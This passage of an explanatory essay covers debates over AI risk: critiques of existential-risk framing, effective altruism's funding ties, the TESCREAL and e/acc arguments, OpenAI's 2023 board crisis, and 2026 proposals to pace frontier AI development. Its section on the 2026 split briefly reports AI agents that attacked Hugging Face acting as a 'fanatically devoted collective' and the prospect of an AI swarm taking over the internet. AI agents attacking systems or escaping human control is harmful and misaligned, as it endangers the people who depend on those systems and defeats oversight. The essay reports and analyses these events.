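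Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing on the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which they admit emphasised existential risk most. They compare it to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of habitat loss. But a climate summit is about warming by definition, whereas the organisers of an AI summit could have chosen discrimination or surveillance. Phillips unintentionally gives the critics another example when he cites the UK's AI Security Institute as an independent voice. He writes that the institute has shifted from evaluating ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks, which is a loss for anyone who relied on it to evaluate the ethical concerns. Warnings from AI companies may have caused the shift, but so may the cyberattacks themselves.

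Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk. This may have influenced the choice of examples, but it otherwise matters little, because readers can check facts such as whether Newsom signed those bills. Most of the examples also date from 2024 or earlier, before the alarm of 2026. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. Their example is removing bias and abuse from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless against an AI takeover.

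AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, makes a version of the complaint that withstands most of these objections. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously. They object to setting priorities by multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because the product outweighs any harm to people alive today, including violations of their rights. They grant that research on present and future harms could inform each other in theory, but argue that in practice this arithmetic always gives priority to the future.

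They add that this suits the companies, because nobody loses money over a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, and a firm can look responsible by funding research on it while avoiding responsibility for the harm the firm does now. As evidence of where resources go, they cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, directed to AI safety research.

That figure reflects one funder's priorities. It would be evidence of distraction only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or surveillance, and a foundation of that kind might as easily have spent it on malaria. The complaint applies better to the companies' own spending, since a company that pays for research on superintelligence could instead have paid to audit the product it sells.

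The objection to the arithmetic also doesn't apply to many of the people who gave the warnings. Hubinger's argument, for example, doesn't depend on counting future generations. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years means 800 million expected deaths among the living, enough to justify urgent attention under almost any ethical view. Loi and colleagues argue that such a percentage is a personal judgement, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by tossing the coin many times. But the belief that the chance is close to zero is just as much a personal judgement, and a government that ignores the warning is relying on it.

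## Does effective altruism's role discredit the warnings?

The $336 million in AI safety grants that AlgorithmWatch objected to came from Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder deeply involved in effective altruism. People in the movement have also paid to train safety researchers, put advisers into government offices in Washington and invested in Anthropic. So when someone warns that AI could escape human control, opponents often answer that this is merely what effective altruists believe. That answer draws a conclusion about a technique from a fact about an ideology, and it needs a premise to connect the two.

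### How effective altruists came to AI

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, writes that they wanted to treat charity like a maths problem and work out which causes did the most good per dollar. According to Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), 80,000 Hours followed two years later, offering career advice and taking its name from the length of a working life. In a 2024 survey, members of the effective altruism movement had an average age of 32. About 69% were men, 75% were white and 70% leaned left.

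Early effective altruists gave mainly to global health, where results are fairly easy to count. The movement took up AI by making the same sort of comparison between causes. Human extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was working on the danger from AI, so a little money might achieve a great deal. But extinction would be just as bad if an asteroid caused it, so moral philosophy alone couldn't justify focusing on AI. The case also depended on a forecast that AI might soon become powerful enough to kill everyone.

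Open Philanthropy set up a team to examine the beliefs about AI that were driving its priorities. Carlsmith (2025), who joined in 2019, summarises the hypotheses the team investigated in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Ajeya Cotra wrote the report on "soon", which used the human brain to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. The foundation did not start with an open mind, and it had already given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. But the team published its reasoning, so a sceptic can check Cotra's estimate for mistakes regardless of who funded it.

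### Bankman-Fried and Washington

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised $704 million within a year, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, including $500 million from two companies Sam Bankman-Fried controlled, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research.

Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known donor. He had lunch with MacAskill in 2012, according to *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) by the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. MacAskill encouraged people to "earn to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street and later founded FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because he had spent its customers' deposits, and a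 jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

The writer Ozy Brennan replies in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud, and that every large movement has some members who do evil. This is a fair defence of the movement's ethics but a weaker one of its judgement, since its leaders had known Bankman-Fried for ten years. The scandal is some evidence about how well they judge founders who promise to get rich for the good of humanity, and people in the movement have trusted Anthropic's founders too. It isn't evidence about AI, because they hadn't come to fear AI on Bankman-Fried's word.

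The hostile Pirate Wires article *Misanthropic Altruism* says that many effective altruists dropped the name after the collapse but kept the ideas, and it counts $1.25 billion in grants from six aligned funders in 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that effective altruism was "a bit of an outdated term". The forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* points out that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of the movement's main funders and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Anyone who argues from what effective altruists believe now has to decide who counts as one, and donations and jobs are a better guide to that than the labels people choose.

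In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies, through a fellowship that the Horizon Institute for Public Service ran. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI. A later *Politico* report, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes, described a gift of more than half a billion dollars from one cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute. (DAIR is the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, and its heading for the item calls the gift a "TESCREAL donation".)

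*Politico*'s reports are good evidence about who has access to legislators. A foundation worried about AI tends to fund advisers who share its worry, so a legislator who hears the same warning from five of them has not heard five independent opinions. But the usefulness of a requirement to report the training of very large models doesn't depend on who drafted it.

The same donors have since put money into elections. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who championed an AI safety bill, raised $1.2 million on the first day of his campaign for Congress, after posts on LessWrong urged people to give. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that the AI industry's new political committees were expected to make an example of him. Neither side's spending is evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

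### The argument of "The TESCREAL Bundle"

Gebru and Torres have made the most ambitious case that an ideology lies behind both the technology and the fear of it. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024) takes its name from the initials of seven ideologies:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become something more than human.
- Extropianism: a libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s, devoted to unlimited growth in intelligence and lifespan.
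- Singularitarianism: machines will soon improve themselves so fast that they leave human intelligence far behind.
- Cosmism: our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: a community around the website LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, that trains people to reason better and gives special attention to AI.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism: the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

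The argument begins with testing. Engineers can test a translation program because they know what it is for. AGI has no such specific purpose, because its makers want it to do everything, and they disagree about what it is. Globaia compares four definitions. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while in the first book on AGI, the editors wanted a program with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". The paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, concludes that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". The paper's examples include Galactica, a Meta model advertised in 2022 for summarising papers, solving maths problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made it write authoritative-sounding nonsense.

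Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people see building an untestable machine as the obvious next step. They answer that the people who set the goals and fund the work believe in these seven ideologies. They group the seven together because the same people keep appearing in them. In the discussion that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres gives the example of Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and whose institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

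Gebru and Torres next argue that transhumanism descends from eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock, chiefly by controlling who had children. From 1909 until 1979, California forcibly sterilised people it called unfit. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In the late twentieth century, a second wave of enthusiasts hoped people would choose to use genetic engineering to bring about improvements within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see transhumanism as part of this second wave, and AGI as an attempt to create a superior being directly.

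They also find the same prejudices in the newer movements. They point out that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. They also quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, describing an internal scoring system that took points off anyone with an average IQ.

Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper's account of present harms in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In that account, rich believers fund the race to AGI. The hope of paradise makes the race look worthwhile, and the fear of doom lets the developers describe themselves as humanity's guardians. They build systems too general to test, and the burden of the energy and labour required falls mostly on poorer people. Investors abandoned Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made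 it obsolete, although the large companies' models do badly in those languages.

Gebru and Torres could be right about most of this without weakening the warnings. Their point about testing supports the warnings, because if nobody can test a general system for safety, building an extremely capable one is dangerous, whatever its builders believe. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, which is close to what Yudkowsky wants.

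The history of eugenics is much less relevant to whether the danger is real. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and DAIR's page links to an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Researchers who measure racial bias in software routinely use correlations, and Galton's views don't make their results less valid. Rejecting a method or a forecast because of its origins is the genetic fallacy. The origins would matter if the old attitudes still affected what people do, for example by making funders indifferent to harm to people they consider less intelligent. Cremer's story is some evidence of such attitudes. It is a serious charge against the movement's priorities, but it isn't evidence about whether engineers can keep control of a machine smarter than they are.

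The line of descent is also weaker where it reaches effective altruism. It runs through transhumanism, which Torres calls the backbone of the bundle, but Gebru remarked in the Truthdig discussion that the ideologies in the second half of the acronym, R-E-A-L, don't have to be transhumanist. She thought all seven shared a drive to maximise some kind of value. Torres replied that this was historically common, but that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

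### How far the seven differ

Brennan accepts part of the paper. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But both assume that the future will get very strange very quickly, that AI will largely determine its course and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant listening to American Republicans and Democrats would notice how much they had in common, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders. Brennan thinks outsiders who read about AI need someone to point out such assumptions.

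The objection is that Torres attributes the assumptions behind a conversation to everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can find the arguments about dangerous AI convincing without wanting to become posthuman. Some people in the movement work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries for malaria nets. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, the futurist David Wood adds that each of the seven labels covers a wide variety of opinions, and that in his experience longtermist arguments seldom guide the daily decisions of people who build technology.

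Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and that many have never heard of them. But people who use the acronym easily lose this distinction. Globaia's list of where the money went includes $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy under xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the small print, the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose director, Dan Hendrycks, advises xAI. Hendrycks has since written an essay warning that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful machines.

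Brennan's defence of how effective altruists behave is less complete. Torres worries that people who dream of a distant paradise will sacrifice anyone to reach it, and Brennan replies that effective altruists have mostly done ordinary things such as raising money and talking to governments. That is reassuring about their past conduct, but less so because a donor who came out of the movement stole from his customers while promising to do good with the proceeds.

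### Builders and opponents in one bundle

A further difficulty is that a theory about why people build AGI has to cover both Andreessen, who wants it built, and Yudkowsky, who wants to forbid it. Torres argues that the bundle contains two schools, accelerationists and doomers, which both want a future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everybody. In an article on effective accelerationism, Torres concludes that its vision of the future and that of effective altruism are "more or less identical".

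This keeps the bundle together, but then the ideology can't explain the warnings. If Andreessen and Yudkowsky share an ideology, yet Andreessen thinks catastrophe unlikely and Yudkowsky thinks it nearly certain, the ideology isn't what makes Yudkowsky so sure. Yudkowsky's own forecast also changed. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence, and a few years later he came to think it might destroy humanity. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes this sort of change as a worry that the plan might backfire, which means the forecast changed while the hope for superintelligence remained.

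The ideology may explain why both men think AGI is possible, near and enormously important. They picked up that belief in overlapping circles, so their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between two strangers would.

In September 2026, Ben Goertzel, whom Gebru and Torres treat as the leading modern Cosmist, used this argument against an effective altruist. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) writes that Coxon feared AGI long before he worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, and that he timed his resignation with help from a network skilled in handling the press. Goertzel thus dismissed a warning by pointing to effective altruism, which Gebru and Torres place in the same supposed bundle as Cosmism.

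If Goertzel has the dates right, we can learn less from Coxon's resignation. A resignation is more alarming when something the employee saw inside the company changed his mind, and someone who was already afraid when he joined may have seen nothing new. But that is no reason to think Coxon is wrong. Goertzel, who has spent his career trying to build AGI, concedes that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

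### What the movement's values decide

Ideology does affect, among other things, how much evidence of danger a donor needs before paying to reduce it. Suppose that malaria nets save a life for every $5,000, so that $1 billion saves 200,000 people, or one 40,000th of the eight billion now alive. A donor who counts only people now alive should prefer to spend that billion on AI safety if it would lower the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 40,000. Bostrom once estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. A donor who counts all of them equally should prefer AI safety if the billion would lower the chance by more than 1 in 5 × 10⁵².

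The first donor needs to know how big the danger is. If the total risk of extinction from AI were one in a million, no grant could reduce it by 1 in 40,000, and the money should go to nets. The second donor hardly needs to know the size of the risk, and Loi and colleagues object to this reasoning. In practice, few people seem to follow it that far. Brennan points out that hardly anyone says AI will almost certainly not arrive for two centuries and then devotes a career to it anyway. Most people who changed careers for AI safety expected advanced AI in their own lifetimes.

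Values also influence which problems get attention. When someone asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present harms such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true of extinction, but it doesn't justify neglecting surveillance now. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urges the movement to widen its work to subjects such as the concentration of power, AI persuasion and the welfare of AI systems. A movement with different values would have chosen different subjects. The movement's values don't always favour caution, since Open Philanthropy funds work on AI's benefits as well as its risks.

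None of these choices settles whether a system will escape control. Brennan thinks this question is what really divides Torres and the longtermists, because both care about future people but disagree about the facts. People who think AI could drive humanity extinct within thirty years will worry most about AI, while those who don't will worry more about the climate.

The movement's values can affect the evidence indirectly. A funder that expects danger will pay people to look for it, so the published research may contain more reasons for fear than it would under a neutral funder. Readers can allow for this by checking the arguments, as they would with studies that factory owners paid for. They can also consider the views of people outside the movement's reach, such as the conference researchers whom Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed.

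### Too close to the companies

Some people who fear AI have nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists are too friendly to the companies to stop them. Connor Williams (2026) makes this argument in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, which the magazine AI Frontiers published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He also thinks effective altruists are too willing to let AI systems inherit the future, and for both reasons he wants humanists to lead instead.

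Effective altruism has close ties to Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many of them from effective altruism. Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it on how dangerous AI might be, and then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. The company's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Shultz (2026) complains in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the share sale has made billionaires and multimillionaires of staff who belong to the movement or sympathise with it. If much of their money goes to AI safety, organisations that ought to campaign against Anthropic will depend on its share price for funding.

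The blogger Faine Greenwood makes a rougher version of the complaint in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). She asks readers to imagine that officials had ignored ordinary drone accidents and paid "Drone Safety Researchers" to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. In her story, the researchers live in the same group houses as the drone companies' staff and go to the same parties. Her point about these social ties is a good one, since people seldom police their friends well. But the dog comparison assumes that the danger is far-fetched, which is what it is meant to prove. Several companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and say openly that they hope to build superintelligence, while no one is making a comparable effort to breed such dogs.

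Williams's other charge, about handing over the future, concerns values directly. Some people think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI systems to replace humanity, a view that its opponents call successionism. A researcher who held it could accurately forecast a loss of control and still advise everyone to carry on, because she wouldn't consider the result a disaster. People who want their grandchildren to inherit the Earth could trust her forecast as much as anyone's, but they would have little reason to follow her advice. Quillette made a milder version of this criticism in 2023, when it urged the movement to "rediscover humanism".

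It is unclear how many effective altruists think this way, and the movement doesn't act as a single group. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day of the share sale and demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to get AI companies to compete on safety.

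Moskovitz shows how mixed the motives can be. He was an early investor in Anthropic, a non-voting observer on its board, and is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. In *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a *New York Times* article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted on LessWrong, he says that he invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they wouldn't profit from it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whose work now depends on the shares.

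If Williams's account of the money is right, the effective altruism movement stands to receive billions from Anthropic and so has an interest in keeping quiet about the company's faults. That is a reason to be wary when effective altruists vouch for Anthropic, and to take their warnings about it more seriously.

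## Do AI companies share one ideology?

Moskovitz wants the companies he has invested in to slow down. Other technology investors want them to speed up, and some support effective accelerationism, or e/acc. Anyone who writes that "the AI industry believes" something therefore has to say who believes it.

### Where e/acc came from

The philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, saw capitalism and technology as one self-reinforcing process that people can't steer. He wanted it to run faster even if it left humanity behind. In 2022 a few Twitter users took up the idea and called it effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a parody of effective altruism. Their leading figure posted as Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded a start-up that designs chips for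 AI. The movement has no membership list. Supporters such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

Verdon's case starts from the work of another physicist, Jeremy England, who has argued that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to fall into arrangements that absorb and release more of it. This may help to explain how life began. Verdon and his co-writers inferred that the universe favours whatever captures the most energy. They think intelligent civilisations and free markets are very good at this, so people should push technology forward and let no central authority hold it back.

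The fact that something captures energy and copies itself is not a reason to help it, since a tumour does both. Even if intelligence tends to spread, the physics doesn't imply that humans will be the ones who have it, and the founders wrote in 2022 that they felt no particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who fears an AI takeover could accept the physics and want to stop the technology because of it.

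### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave accelerationism its best-known statement in October 2023. In it, he lists Beff Jezos and Nick Land among his "patron saints", along with Adam Smith and the Ayn Rand character John Galt.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen argues that economic growth makes people better off and can come only from a larger population, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He thinks markets develop technology better than planners do, because prices combine knowledge that no planner has. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and argues that delaying it will lead to deaths it would have prevented, which he describes as "a form of murder".

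Whether delay would cause more deaths overall depends on how dangerous the technology is. Suppose faster AI progress would save a million lives a year. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would save just as many on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 8,000. Andreessen therefore needs a reason to think that delay would reduce the risk by less than this. He gives none in the manifesto, but a few months earlier he had argued in an essay that AI is only mathematics and code and can't come to want anything.

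Not all of his examples support his argument. He hopes AI will prevent deaths in car crashes, but automatic emergency braking doesn't need the largest language models, so limiting those models needn't delay it.

According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), Andreessen would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing down if he had not added a list of enemies. He says these enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "risk management" and seven other terms as names for a single campaign of demoralisation that has lasted six decades, and he traces many of its ideas to Communism.

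Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its present meaning only in 2002. He is a transhumanist who hopes, as Andreessen does, that our descendants will settle other planets. Internet companies use "trust and safety" to mean the work of removing fraud and abuse from their own sites.

Advocates of these ideas also disagree with one another. Gebru, from AI ethics, and Luccioni, known for measuring AI's energy use, both object to the alarm about extinction, while Tegmark prioritizes preventing extinction over addressing present harms such as surveillance.

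Each idea on the list can be a reason to refuse a technology company something it wants, so to an investor they may well look like one thing. According to the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, Andreessen had soured on the Biden administration by late 2023 over antitrust action, cryptocurrency regulation and a proposed tax on billionaires. These grievances help explain why he grouped the ideas as he did, but they are no reason to reject what he writes about growth. As Fortune (2023) objected, risk management, sustainability and ethics don't have to prevent technological progress, and can help decide its direction.

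Gebru and Torres grouped Andreessen with Yudkowsky, and Andreessen listed Yudkowsky's cause alongside Gebru's. Neither grouping would help predict what Andreessen, Yudkowsky or Gebru thinks about a particular law.

### Why OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and five days later he returned as chief executive. Many people explained the episode as a conflict between effective altruists, who wanted to slow AI down, and accelerationists, who wanted to release it.

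This story had some basis. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors had a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. Four directors voted to remove Altman. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of a leading effective altruist charity, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran a team that studied how to control superintelligence. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and he kept his seat when Altman came back.

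The accelerationist label also fits Altman poorly. Six months earlier he had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, and he had asked the US Senate to require licences for powerful models.

The board said it removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Emmett Shear, who then ran the company for about two days, said the directors had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The directors who took over hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development, and his conduct did not require his removal. But OpenAI published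 only a summary, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account of a finding that helped its chief executive.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had sent a 52-page memo about Altman only to the independent directors, because he feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear if he heard of them. The Marketing AI Institute reports that the memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting his executives against one another. Sun (2025), in *Ilya's 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*, concluded that bad governance, not ideology, caused the crisis.

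Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave similar evidence at the trial in 2026. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a more serious example, in which Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. Murati testified that she did not think he was telling the truth.

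Murati and Sutskever are not fully independent witnesses, because Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from her. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he had not tried to deceive the board, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. He also doubted that concerns about his candour were the directors' full reason for firing him, since they had asked him to come back the next morning, according to the Daily Journal.

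Ideology may still have affected how much the distrust mattered. Any board would mind if its chief executive misled a colleague about a safety review, but directors who think a later model could be catastrophic will mind much more. McCauley testified that the board doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was overseeing the company, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Her testimony is hard to reconcile with a summary that gives safety no part. The directors most likely lost trust in Altman for ordinary reasons and acted on it partly because of their beliefs about AI.

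Beliefs about AI also help explain how much the directors were willing to risk. According to Sutskever, when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, a view few boards would share. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders at first expressed "excitement", Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Toner disputes Sutskever's recollection that other directors supported the idea.

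The staff's behaviour doesn't fit the story of altruists against accelerationists well. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Sutskever himself signed. So did a safety researcher named Campbell, but not in support of acceleration. SarkariForms reports that she told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

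At the trial, both sides claimed to be protecting OpenAI's purpose. Musk said he was defending its original safety mission, while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control the company and pass it to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). But the case concerned OpenAI's shift toward profit, so the verdict doesn't settle why the board fired Altman.

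### The split of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were all calling for slower development. Amodei gives two reasons in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet.

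He proposes three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This needs government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
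- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

Amodei adds that pacing does not mean halting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human control. It would also require companies to assess risks and submit to tests and audits.

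Altman and Musk both welcomed the September plan (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). Only days earlier, Musk had called the alarm over Coxon's resignation a "psy op" that somebody had been preparing for a long time (Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also called for slower development. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) contrasts these men with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who were trying to win over the public with a more positive message about AI's benefits.

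The two groups mostly agree about how capable AI is. Huang wrote in September that "AGI has arrived". He has a financial interest in fast development, since Nvidia sells chips to the laboratories and slower training could reduce its sales. But ownership doesn't reliably predict opinion. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and in November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic.

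Political donations show another split among AI companies. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. It supports replacing state AI laws with a single, light set of national rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator. Meta set up committees of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards.

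Brockman paid for a campaign against the sponsor of a state safety law, and fifteen months later he co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The two positions could be consistent if he wants national or industry-wide rules instead of state ones. Still, a reader who knew only about his donations would not have expected him to call for limits.

### Ceilings and speed limits

Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that OpenAI's proposal began when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on a measure called perplexity and suggested it as a basis for shared limits. A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Companies would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits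 could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. If it gave every correct word a probability of 1/8, its perplexity would be 8, meaning that it was as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. The general formula is:

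*perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)*

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word. A lower score is better.

The score reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and automatic feedback strengthens whatever worked. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could manipulate it, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

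Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much a cap would miss. He compared models of equal perplexity that anyone can download and found that their general capability score still rose 52% as fast as the best models' did (likely range 35% to 75%). If that applied to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. He isn't sure that it does, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the stages it doesn't cover.

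Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests other things to track, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

Limiting how capable models may be also has different commercial effects from limiting how fast they may improve. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on a test, a rival's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year. Under a ceiling of 110, the rival catches up within two years. Under a speed limit of 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead indefinitely. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei asked for limits on the rate of progress, and OpenAI, which was behind, asked for ceilings.

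Each proposal therefore suits the company that made it, but this is weak evidence of motive. OpenAI's ceilings would change, and the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would monitor the leading company as closely as any other.

### Are they serious?

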